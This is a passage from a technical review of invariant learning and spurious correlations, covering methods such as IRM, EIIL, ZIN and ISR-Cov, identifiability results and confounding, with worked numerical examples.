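Lin and colleagues tested this in practice with a second dataset, MCOLOR, which uses the same coloured digits but follows world B. Colour is the stable feature and agrees with the label 85% of the time, while shape is spurious. The pooled training data are practically the same as those of Colored MNIST, but in the MCOLOR test set, shape rather than colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

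Lin and colleagues compared ERM with two methods that try to be robust without environment labels. Learning from failure (LfF) trains two networks together. One learns easy patterns, and the other gives extra weight to the examples that the first gets wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduced EIIL, which divides the pooled data into artificial environments and then applies a method such as IRM. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also ran IRM with the true environment labels.

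| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels did well on one dataset and badly on the other. Their averages across the two datasets are close to what the example predicts. A rule that always follows colour should average 47.5%, and ERM and LfF averaged 47.3% and 47.7%. A rule that always follows shape should average 42.5%, as EIIL did. IRM, which uses environment labels, averaged 75.6%.

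EIIL matches IRM on Colored MNIST with less information, but it fails on MCOLOR, which shows that its inductive bias happened to suit Colored MNIST. The right bias depends on the task, since a classifier should use colour to grade tomatoes for ripeness but ignore it when reading handwritten digits.

### The bias in inferred environments

EIIL first trains a reference classifier by ERM. It then splits the training examples into two environments so that the relationship between the classifier's outputs and the labels differs as much as possible from one to the other. Finally, it trains a new predictor whose outputs must have the same relationship to the labels in both environments.

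Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier uses only the spurious feature, the best split puts the examples in which that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. With Colored MNIST, colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, a much larger difference than the 90% and 80% in the original environments. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both new environments. In Creager and colleagues' experiments, EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the test set, and IRM with the original environments reached 65.5%.

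But the method would make the same split on MCOLOR, where it removes the stable feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires knowing in advance either the spurious feature or a reference classifier that extracts it. Using ERM as the reference means assuming that whatever ERM relies on is spurious.

Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by varying how often the label in Colored MNIST disagrees with the digit's shape. When the rate of disagreement was above 20%, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the ERM reference relied on shape. EIIL then failed, while ERM did well. When they replaced the reference with a hand-coded classifier that used only colour, EIIL did well at every rate of disagreement.

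A synthetic experiment by Lin and colleagues shows the same reversal. When the spurious feature agreed with the label 85% of the time on average and the stable feature agreed 80% of the time, EIIL had 49% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 26% for ERM. When the stable feature agreed 90% of the time instead, EIIL had 17% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 57% for ERM.

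Other methods make similar assumptions, often about how quickly a network learns each feature. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two networks on separate halves of the data and change some of the labels to match each network's confident mistakes on the other half. This makes both networks rely increasingly on the features they learned most easily. The examples that either network gets wrong then form the second environment. On Colored MNIST, using the resulting environments raised accuracy on the worst-off group of test examples from about 10% to 69.7%. Pezeshki and colleagues justify the procedure by saying that spurious correlations are often easier and faster to learn.

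More recent papers tend to state such assumptions openly. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes the "strong spurious assumption" that a model becomes biased only when the spurious features are stronger than the others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if the relative strengths of the features meet a "simplicity bias condition". A user can then judge whether the assumption suits the task, but cannot confirm it from the pooled data.

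Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, look for the weakest assumptions that would make it possible to identify stable features. They study classifying graphs, such as molecules, in which one part is stable and another is spurious. Their impossibility proof uses a case where the two parts are equally predictive after pooling. Suppose the stable part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. If each environment contributes half the data, both parts disagree with the label 20% of the time in the pooled data, and exchanging them leaves the pooled distribution unchanged.

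To rule this out, Chen and colleagues assume that the spurious part's relation to the label varies across the training environments, and that whichever part is the stronger predictor in one environment is the stronger predictor in all of them. They prove that both assumptions are necessary. The second assumption does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it does, because worlds A and B both satisfy the two assumptions. X₂ is the stronger predictor in every environment of both worlds, but it is spurious in A and stable in B.

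Their positive theorem also requires the learner to already have two subsets of the data between which the spurious part's relation to the label differs in a suitable way. In practice, their method obtains these subsets from an ERM model's right and wrong answers, much as EIIL does. It reached 68.9% accuracy on a graph version of Colored MNIST, where ERM reached 21.6%. But any method that succeeds on such data by following shape will also follow shape on the mirror image, because it receives the same data.

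A strong correlation with the label does not reliably show whether a feature is spurious or stable. *FiLoRA* (2026) measures how much information different groups of features carry about the label in datasets that combine several kinds of input. In a dataset of emotional speech recordings, superficial visual features were about as informative as facial expressions. In a dataset of films labelled by genre, some features of appearance and setting were more informative than several features that mattered to the task.

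### What an auxiliary variable has to satisfy

Many datasets include a variable that carries some of the information an environment label would, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues call this an auxiliary variable, Z, and their method, ZIN, uses it to divide the data. ZIN searches for the split of Z's values that makes the chosen features look most unstable, and for features that predict well without looking unstable under any split.

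Write H(Y | A) for the conditional entropy of the label given A, which is the lowest average logarithmic loss that a predictor using only A can achieve. Let V be the full set of stable features. Lin and colleagues require two conditions:

1. Once V is known, no split based on Z helps to predict the label. That is, H(Y | V, split) = H(Y | V) for every split.
2. For each spurious feature S, some split based on Z does help. That is, H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, split) is at least some positive constant C.

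Suppose the two environments in the two-feature example are last year and this year, and the learner has the date of each case. In world A, splitting the data by year doesn't help a predictor that uses X₁, but it lowers the entropy for a predictor that uses X₂ from 0.610 to 0.595 bits, so both conditions hold. In world B, the split doesn't help a predictor that uses X₂, but it lowers the entropy for one that uses X₁ from 0.811 to 0.802 bits. With enough data, the learner can detect these small differences and determine which world it is in.

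Lin and colleagues prove that under these conditions and some technical assumptions, ZIN selects exactly the stable features. A set that contains a spurious feature is penalized, and if the penalty's weight is large enough, it outweighs any gain in accuracy. A set that omits a stable feature is not penalized but gives less accurate predictions. The technical assumptions are that the model can come close to the best possible predictor, that adding a feature never cancels the penalty for a spurious one, and that every feature carries some information the others lack. The theorem covers a learner that selects from a list of known features. Lin and colleagues extend it to inputs that mix the features linearly, but give no guarantee for general nonlinear mixtures, such as images.

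The two conditions are also necessary for ZIN to work. If condition 1 fails, some split makes a stable feature look unstable, and ZIN rejects it. If condition 2 fails for a spurious feature, including that feature incurs no penalty and improves training accuracy, so ZIN keeps it. Variation is needed even when the true environment labels are known. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the stable features can be impossible to identify, even from unlimited labelled environments, if the spurious features behave alike in all of them.

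Condition 1 explains why a learner cannot safely create environments from the inputs and labels. If a split can depend on the label, it can put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. Every feature then looks unstable, even the stable ones. EIIL assigns each example to an environment individually, so it violates condition 1.

In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, each example had two map coordinates, and the spurious correlation changed only along the second. The table shows accuracy in the worst test environment for different choices of Z.

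| Variable used as Z | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate only | None | 77.2% |
| First coordinate only | 2 | 16.8% |
| The input | 1 | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | 1 | 58.9% |

Real data gave similar results. One task was to recognise smiling faces, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training photographs. ERM had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN, without access to gender, did no better when Z was one other attribute of the face, but reached 67.3% when Z consisted of seven. In another task, models classified land cover from satellite data and were tested in Africa, which the training data did not include. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Climate is a poorer choice because it carries information about the land cover itself, which violates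 condition 1.

With a variable such as time, one must also decide how finely to divide it into environments. If every moment counts as its own environment, each environment contains a single example. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) analyses this case for REx, a method that penalises differences in risk between environments, and shows that REx can have at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify the stable feature.

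### Other sources of the missing knowledge

To check condition 1, a user would have to know which features are stable, which is what the learner is meant to identify. In practice, the user needs some knowledge of how Z relates to the label. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this requirement by choosing Z from the input features that are statistically independent of the label, a property the learner can check from the data.

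Tan and colleagues assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal model makes them so, never because two influences cancel out. Under this assumption, every effect of the label depends on it, so a feature that is independent of the label can't be one of its effects. Condition 1 follows because, in a structural causal model, variables that are not effects of the label carry no further information about it once its direct causes are known. The argument also requires that features independent of the label exist and that they reveal the instability of every spurious feature.

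The two-feature example shows what can go wrong without faithfulness. Let Z record whether X₁ and X₂ agree. They agree 67.5% of the time for either label, so Z is independent of the label. But in world A, the stable feature X₁ matches the label in 94% of the cases where the two features agree and in only 35% of the others, so splitting the data by Z would make X₁ look highly unstable. Z passes the independence test even though it is partly an effect of the label, because the agreement rate happens to be the same for both labels.

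Puli and colleagues use knowledge about the stable features instead. If someone knows that an animal's overall shape matters, they can cut each image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shape but leaves most of the background. A model that still predicts the label from shuffled images must be using the background, so its predictions can be used to correct a second model. This closed more than 80% of the gap between ERM and methods given the nuisance, both in classifying birds on land and water backgrounds and in classifying the logical relation between sentences, where they shuffled the words. The approach is imperfect because a bird's beak can be small enough to fit in a single patch and survive the shuffling.

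## How many labelled environments are needed, and when no number is enough

Two labelled environments were enough for the example with two binary features, because the learner only had to choose between two candidates. When the input mixes stable and spurious features, as the pixels of a photograph do, the learner may need many more environments, and in some settings no number is enough.

### Invariant causal prediction and IRM

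Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction, which assumes that the environments differ only by interventions on variables other than the label. The method tests whether the label could have the same relation to a subset of the observed variables in all environments. It repeats this test for every subset and keeps only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. The full set of the label's direct causes passes, so apart from sampling error, the method keeps only direct causes.

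Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe two situations in which this method fails. In the first, the amount of noise in the label changes between environments, so even the direct causes fail the test. In the second, the learner observes only mixtures of the relevant variables. For example, each pixel of a photograph may depend on both the animal and the background, so no subset of pixels isolates the animal.

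IRM learns a representation Φ instead of selecting variables. Write R_e for the risk in environment e and w for a classifier that takes Φ(X) as its input. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to the constraint that in every training environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w.

Kamath and colleagues show that for squared and logistic loss, this constraint holds exactly when the average label given Φ(X) is the same in all training environments where that value of Φ(X) occurs. In Colored MNIST, with labels −1 and 1, the average label given the shape is ±0.5 in both training environments, so a representation that keeps only shape satisfies the constraint. The average label given the colour is ±0.6 in one environment and ±0.8 in the other, so a representation that keeps only colour violates it.

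The constraint is hard to enforce, because it contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty for practical use. They let Φ output a single number, fix the classifier as multiplication by w = 1, and minimise

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when a slight rescaling of the predictor's outputs would not change the risk in environment e. With λ = 0 the objective is ERM, and a larger λ enforces the condition more strictly.

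Researchers hoped that each additional environment would rule out some representations that use spurious features, until only stable ones remained. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear representations. If the inputs have d dimensions and the representation has rank r, roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough to make the classifier optimal in all environments. They did not prove what happens with fewer environments.

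### The Gaussian model

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer this question in a model with Gaussian features:

- The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- There are d_c stable features, z_c, with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment.
- There are d_e spurious features, z_e, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment. (Rosenfeld and colleagues call these features "environmental".)
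- The learner observes x = f(z_c, z_e), where f never maps two different sets of features to the same input.

The features are all independent given the label. The learner has unlimited data from E labelled environments, so there is no sampling error. The stable predictor, which is the best predictor that uses only the stable features, has log-odds of 2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² + log(η/(1 − η)). Its coefficients and risk are the same in every environment.

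### The threshold in the linear case

When f and Φ are linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues find that IRM returns the stable predictor if and only if E is greater than d_e. The proof uses the fact that, in logistic regression, the best coefficient for a Gaussian feature with mean y·m and variance s² is 2m/s². Such a feature therefore satisfies IRM's constraint if m/s² is the same in every environment, even if m and s² both change.

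Suppose E is at most d_e and the spurious means are linearly independent. Then there is a unit vector p and a number t > 0 such that

p·μ_e = t·σ_e² in every training environment,

because this is a system of only E linear equations in d_e unknowns. The feature p·z_e has mean y·t·σ_e² and variance σ_e², so its best coefficient is 2t in every environment. A representation that adds this feature to the stable ones satisfies the constraint. It also contains more information about the label, so its training risk is strictly lower than that of the stable predictor, and IRM prefers it.

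For example, suppose the two labels are equally common and all the features have variance 1. The one stable feature has mean y. The two spurious features have means (2y, y) in the first environment and (y, 2y) in the second. Each spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the two has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. A predictor that uses the stable feature and this sum has an error rate of 0.95% in training, compared with 15.9% for the stable predictor. If the spurious means become (−2y, −y) in the test environment, the error rate of the predictor that uses the sum rises to 93%.

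A third environment usually solves the problem. The coordinates sum to 3 everywhere on the line through (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the third environment's point is off this line, no combination of the spurious features has the same mean in all three environments.

The same argument works in any dimension when the variances are equal. The representation is Φ(x) = A·z_c + B·z_e, where A and B are matrices. Given the label, the representation has the same covariance in every environment, so one classifier can be optimal everywhere only if the representation also has the same mean. This requires B(μ_e − μ_e′) = 0 for every pair of environments. If there are d_e + 1 means that do not all lie in one hyperplane, their differences span all d_e dimensions, so B must be zero.

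Rosenfeld and colleagues state the same threshold for environments with different variances, but their proof for that case uses a condition that cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. Suppose the stable feature is the same as in the previous example, and the only spurious feature has mean y and variance 1 in one environment and mean 2.1y and variance 2 in the other. The combination 0.795z_c + z_e has a mean-to-variance ratio of 1.10 in both environments, and its error rates are 8% and 4%. IRM therefore selects it over the stable predictor, although E = 2 and d_e = 1. In general, d_e + 2 environments are enough when the variances differ, apart from exceptional coincidences.

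Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation with three stable and six spurious features. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. When the spurious correlations reversed, IRM generally did about as badly as ERM with up to six environments and far better with more than six, though it occasionally found the stable solution with exactly six. IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty's weight and the learning rate were carefully tuned.

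In applications, the number of spurious dimensions is likely to be much larger than the number of environments. The resulting failure can be large, because a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still outperform the stable predictor in training. In simulations with variance 1, this remained possible until E was close to d_e − d_c. Alternatives to IRM have similar problems. REx does not penalise the sum of the two spurious features in the example above, because a predictor that uses it has the same risk in both environments.

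### Whether a different method could do better

When only the means differ, as in that example, no method can do better. Given the label y, the stable feature (which has mean y) and the sum of the spurious features each have the same distribution in both environments. The same data could therefore come from a second world where the sum is stable and the feature with mean y is spurious but happened not to change during training. Both worlds fit the Gaussian model, with one stable and two spurious dimensions.

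Suppose the means of the three features in the test environment are (y, −1.5y, −1.5y) in the first world and (−y, 1.5y, 1.5y) in the second. In each world, the stable feature behaves as it did in training. But the inputs with label 1 in one world have the same distribution as the inputs with label −1 in the other. Any predictor's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so no learner can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy in both.

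If the variances of the spurious features differ too, two environments can be enough regardless of d_e. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduces an algorithm, ISR-Cov, that needs only a constant number of environments. An extended version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), explains that the algorithm takes two environments with different covariances, computes the covariance matrix of the inputs with a given label in each, and subtracts one matrix from the other. The stable features contribute equally to both matrices, so their contribution cancels. The directions in which the difference is zero are exactly the combinations of inputs that depend only on stable features.

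In this case, IRM needs more than d_e environments because of a defect in its objective. IRM accepts any feature whose mean and variance change in proportion, while ISR-Cov rejects such a feature because its variance changes. ISR-Mean, a companion algorithm that compares only means, needs a number of environments proportional to the number of spurious dimensions.

ISR-Cov's efficiency depends heavily on the model. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, also note that a simple algorithm can succeed with a constant number of environments in their own model, but they describe it as extremely brittle. They wanted a guarantee for something closer to the feature-matching methods used in practice. Their model lets the spurious features have an arbitrary covariance matrix in each environment, plus a random perturbation. They prove that ERM and IRM can still fail when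 E is at most d_e, and propose the following algorithm:

1. Divide the environments into small groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of independent directions in which the covariance of the inputs, given the label, is the same in every environment.
3. Discard the other directions, and repeat with the next group until the number of remaining directions equals the number of stable features, which the algorithm has to know.
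4. Train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

With high probability, each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions and none of the stable ones. The number of environments needed therefore grows only logarithmically with d_e, so going from a thousand spurious dimensions to a million roughly doubles it. The algorithm uses new environments in each round because a spurious combination that happens to match across one group is unlikely to match across the next. It had the highest test accuracy of the methods Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared in simulations with three stable and 32 spurious dimensions. They acknowledge that the guarantee relies on a linear model with fairly special assumptions.

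### Rank, diversity and sample size

Zhou and colleagues ask how many environments a learner needs and how many examples it needs from each. In their main model, the d-dimensional input space splits into a stable subspace of dimension k and a spurious subspace of dimension d − k. The label Y is a number, equal to a linear function of the stable part of the input plus noise. The spurious part is μ_e·Y plus noise, and only the vector μ_e differs between environments.

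For a candidate subspace V of dimension k, they compare the label's distribution given the projection of the input onto V in each pair of environments. The invariance gap of V is the largest expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions. The stable subspace has a gap of zero, and the criterion identifies it if and only if no other subspace of dimension k does. This uniqueness result is close to a definition, so a condition that guarantees uniqueness is more informative. Zhou and colleagues use the matrix

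F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of environments. Apart from exceptional coincidences, the stable subspace is identifiable if F has rank d − k, which means that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction. E environments provide at most E − 1 independent differences, so this requires at least d − k + 1 environments. That is one more than the number of spurious dimensions, as in the Gaussian model with equal variances.

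The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. One set of synthetic tasks had d = 20 and k = 4, so the condition would require 17 environments, but exhaustive search did well with four. The stable features were individual coordinates of the input, so the search only had to compare 4,845 possible sets rather than a continuum of subspaces. Knowing the candidate features in advance can greatly reduce the number of environments needed.

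For the sample size, let γ be the largest difference between two environments in any component of μ_e. Under further regularity conditions, including that the environments vary enough in every spurious direction, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(E·γ²).

With less than half this number, every estimator has at least a constant error in the worst case. With more than twice this number, some estimator has an expected squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed. In a synthetic experiment, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method correctly selected from 20% to 100%.

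Even if the data are sufficient, finding the stable subspace may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct tasks, some with only two environments, that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. Any fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that succeeded with the same data would also solve a sparse recovery problem that they assume to be hard. They motivate this assumption with a conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs, but do not derive it from the conjecture. On their synthetic tasks, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

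### When the representation is non-linear

If f can be any non-linear function, having more than d_e environments no longer guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. In the simple case where the spurious features have variance 1 and d_e is large, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie about √d_e from its mean. The construction fixes a number ε > 1 and, for each training environment, places a ball of radius √(ε·d_e) around each of the two label means, μ_e and −μ_e.

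- If z_e is inside one of the balls, Φ outputs the stable features and replaces the spurious ones with zeros.
- If z_e is outside all the balls, Φ outputs both the stable and the spurious features.

The classifier uses the coefficients that ERM would choose. The result is identical to the stable predictor inside the balls and to the ERM predictor outside them. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

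p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, p is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. IRM's gradient penalty is at most of order p² (about 10⁻¹¹) times a factor that depends on the dimension and the size of the means. On the exceptional inputs the predictor has ERM's lower risk, so it can achieve a lower value of IRM's objective than the stable predictor. With d_e = 1,000, p is below 10⁻⁵⁴, and no realistic training set would contain an exceptional input.

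Now suppose that the test environment's spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e away from the centre of every ball, for some δ > 0. If its variance is also 1, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but a fraction q of test inputs, where

q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π).

This formula is very conservative. With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, the balls have a radius of 14.1. For five training environments and a test mean 19.1 from every centre, the formula gives a q above 1, which guarantees nothing. But the edge of each ball is at least five standard deviations from the test mean, so the ten balls together contain at most about 3 in a million test inputs.

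The test error exceeds 0.975 − q if two further conditions hold. The first is that ERM's coefficients β for the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment, meaning that β·μ_e ≥ 2(1 − γ)‖μ_e‖² for some γ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the γ of Zhou and colleagues). The second is that the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough. Formally, the test mean is −Σ_e a_e·μ_e for some non-negative weights a_e such that

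Σ_e a_e‖μ_e‖² ≥ (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + ½|log(η/(1 − η))| + s)/(1 − γ),

where s is the standard deviation of the ERM predictor's log-odds given the label. The average log-odds in favour of the correct label are then at least two standard deviations below zero, so the ERM predictor is wrong at least 97.7% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and that IRM barely penalizes it, but not that training a neural network would find it. With a realistic amount of data, changing the objective would not provide a guarantee either, unless f is restricted. Consider a second world where f is the same inside the balls, but outside them it produces the input that −z_c would have produced in the first world. With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, a sample of 10,000 training examples has at least a 96% chance of containing no input that could distinguish the worlds. Suppose the two labels are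 equally common, and the test environments in the two worlds have opposite spurious means, far from all the balls. Almost all inputs with label 1 in one world then look like inputs with label −1 in the other, so every predictor's error rates in the two worlds add up to nearly 1.

Training environments that cover the space of possible environments would avoid the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM could then be expected to do just as well. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, include a version of this coverage among their sufficient conditions for generalisation, and note that a learner cannot verify such conditions with few training environments. Lu and colleagues instead assume that the distribution of the hidden features, given the label and the environment, belongs to a general exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians.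 They prove that a learner can then recover the hidden features up to simple transformations and find the label's direct causes, even when the representation and classifier are non-linear. This identifiability result does not establish how much data the learner would need.

### Invariant predictors that still fail

The practical version of IRM can also fail on simple inputs. Kamath and colleagues use a two-bit version of Colored MNIST in which shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The original form of IRM learns to use shape alone. The practical form, which only checks whether rescaling the outputs would reduce the loss, learns to be much more confident when colour agrees with shape. In a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, its squared loss is 0.38,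 compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the original form of IRM. All three still predict the label indicated by shape, so their error rates are the same and only their confidence differs.

Adding similar environments does not help. For squared loss, the practical constraint gives one equation per environment,

E[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)] = 0.

If the predictor treats the two labels symmetrically, the only unknowns are its output when both bits are 1 and its output when shape is 1 and colour is −1. The equation is linear in how often colour disagrees with the label, so the equations for any two environments imply those for all the others. They have four solutions, but only two are invariant in the original sense. One follows shape, and the other always outputs zero. The learner chooses the solution with the lowest training loss, which is the wrong one however many environments there are, if colour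 disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them.

The original form of IRM can also select a poor predictor, even when it correctly identifies every invariant predictor, because a feature with a stable relation to the label may not remain useful. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, there are two features with values −1, 0 and 1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times that feature's value. This holds in every environment, but no invariant predictor uses both features. The second feature carries no information on its own when it is 0, and its chance of being 0 varies between environments. If that chance is below one third in all the training environments, IRM selects the predictor that uses the second feature. In a new environment where the second feature is nearly always 0, this predictor's loss is close to 0.50, the same as always predicting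 zero. Using the first feature would have given a loss of 0.47 in every environment.

Kamath and colleagues also study when invariance in the training environments extends to new ones. Suppose a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines the environment, and the data distribution changes continuously with θ. Even if the learner sees every environment with θ below ¼, a predictor that is invariant in all of them may not be invariant in the rest. But if the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, their behaviour on any small interval determines their behaviour everywhere. If there are also only finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two environments are enough to find the predictors that are invariant in the whole family. The learner cannot tell from the training data whether the functions remain analytic beyond the observed range.

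Finite samples create a further difficulty. Suppose colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three environments, and shape disagrees 25% of the time in each. IRM then learns to use shape. But when Kamath and colleagues changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, to imitate sampling error, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the strict form of the practical constraint. A penalty with a moderate weight tolerates such errors, but there is no principled way to choose the weight.

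### Why classification needs overlap

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions no number of training environments is enough for a deterministic algorithm to achieve the best possible worst-case error. In their model of classification, a linear boundary in the space of stable features determines the label, which is then flipped at random with probability q < ½, so the best possible worst-case error is q. If the stable features in training are bounded and always at least some minimum distance from the boundary, every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some environment that fits the model.

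The proof uses two labelling rules whose boundaries are tilted relative to each other. Suppose there are two stable features, the first always at least 1 or at most −1 in training, and the second always between −1 and 1. Without label noise, one rule assigns label 1 when the first feature is positive, and the other assigns it when the first feature exceeds half the second. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree at the point (0.2, 1). If all test inputs lie in the wedge between the two boundaries, every predictor's error rates under the two rules add up to 1. More training environments with the same gap in the first feature would not distinguish the rules.

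Linear regression avoids this problem because each label gives the approximate value of a linear function, whereas a class label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. Enough varied points determine the linear function everywhere, so the guarantee for IRM in linear regression doesn't require the training and test features to overlap, provided that there are enough sufficiently different environments.

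In classification, the stable features in the test environment must stay within their training support. Ahuja and colleagues show that ERM and IRM can still fail if the spurious features move outside theirs. Suppose the label equals a stable bit, and a spurious bit usually agrees with it. A linear classifier that gives the stable bit a weight of 1 and the spurious bit a weight of 0.5 makes no errors in any training environment, so IRM does not rule it out, however many training environments there are. But if the spurious feature takes the value 10 in the test environment, it outweighs the stable bit.

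Changing the objective can fix this failure. Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict equally well. A representation that uses both bits has higher entropy than one that uses only the stable bit, so the learner drops the spurious bit. On a synthetic task of this type with three environments, ERM and IRM had error rates of 42% and 45%, while ERM with the bottleneck had 0%. With six environments, IRM's error rate was still 46%.

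The bottleneck succeeds here because the stable features contain all the information the input carries about the label. If a spurious feature adds information, as colour does in Colored MNIST, low entropy alone may favour the wrong feature, and the learner also needs IRM's constraint. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend combining the bottleneck with IRM's constraint when it is unclear which case applies. Their guarantee for classification in the first case assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. It also requires the stable features to stay within their training support, since otherwise the tilted boundary makes the combined method fail too.

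## Hidden common causes and inputs outside the training range

The results on labelled environments assume that the input contains the stable features in some form. But often an unobserved variable, such as how ill each patient looked to the doctor, affects both the input and the label. This hidden common cause creates an association between the two, known as confounding, which can change when the input is produced in a new way.

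Christiansen and colleagues analyse this situation with a structural causal model in four parts:

- A is an exogenous variable, which nothing else in the model affects. The learner sees it in training but can't use it for prediction.
- H is a hidden variable.
- X := g(A) + a noise term that may depend on H.
- Y := f(X) + ξ, where ξ is a noise term with mean zero that may also depend on H.

They call f the causal function. The test distributions come from interventions on X or A, which leave f and the distribution of ξ unchanged. Under their definition, generalisation is possible only if a single function has near-optimal worst-case risk, measured by squared error, in every model that gives the same training distribution.

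The model also covers cases where an input is an effect of the label, as colour is in Colored MNIST, because it only has to match the training and test distributions. The label's noise influences both that input and the label, so it can serve as H.

### Causation and confounding can look the same

Let X be the dose of a drug and Y a fatigue score, each measured as a difference from its average, and let all noise terms have variance 1.

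- In world A, X is noise and Y := X + noise. The drug causes fatigue.
- In world B, H is the severity of the illness, X := H and Y := H + noise. Severe cases get higher doses and are more tired, but the drug has no effect.

If H and the noise are normally distributed, X and Y have the same joint distribution in both worlds. If a hospital then gives everyone the dose x, the best slope for predicting fatigue from the dose is 1 in world A and 0 in world B. The error of a predictor with slope b exceeds the lowest possible error by (1 − b)²x² in world A and by b²x² in world B, so for any b the excess is at least x²/4 in at least one world.

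The learner can sometimes use the exogenous variable to distinguish these worlds. Suppose some doctors prescribe higher doses than others, and which doctor is on duty is unrelated to severity and affects fatigue only through the dose. Economists call such a variable an instrument. If the drug causes fatigue, patients of doctors who prescribe more will be more tired on average. If f is linear with slope β, then β = Cov(A, Y)/Cov(A, X). The learner has to assume that the conditions on A hold, because it cannot fully test them. Jakobsen (2021) stresses in *Causality and Generalizability* that nobody can infer causal effects from observational data without some unfalsifiable causal assumptions.

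### The unknown scale of a hidden cause

Knowing the causal function exactly may still not be enough. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with the following class of models, in which σ is a positive number:

- H := σε_H
- X := γA + ε_X + H/σ
- Y := βX + ε_Y + H/σ

The noise terms are independent, and I take them to have variance 1 below.

Substituting ε_H for H/σ turns the last two equations into X := γA + ε_X + ε_H and Y := βX + ε_Y + ε_H. Neither equation contains σ, so the training distribution is the same for every σ. In the drug example, σ is the unit in which someone might have measured severity, but the learner has no severity measurements.

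Now consider the intervention X := iH, where i is a positive number. The hospital might start to set each dose in proportion to a severity score that the predictor doesn't receive. Then X = iσε_H, which means that ε_H = X/(iσ). Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = βX + ε_H + ε_Y = (β + 1/(iσ))·X + ε_Y.

The best slope is therefore β + 1/(iσ), which depends on σ. (The summary of this distribution in the paper omits a factor of σ and the term ε_Y, but it implies the same slope.) With β = 1 and i = 1, the best slope is 11 if σ = 0.1, 2 if σ = 1, and 1.1 if σ = 10. A predictor with slope b has an expected squared error of

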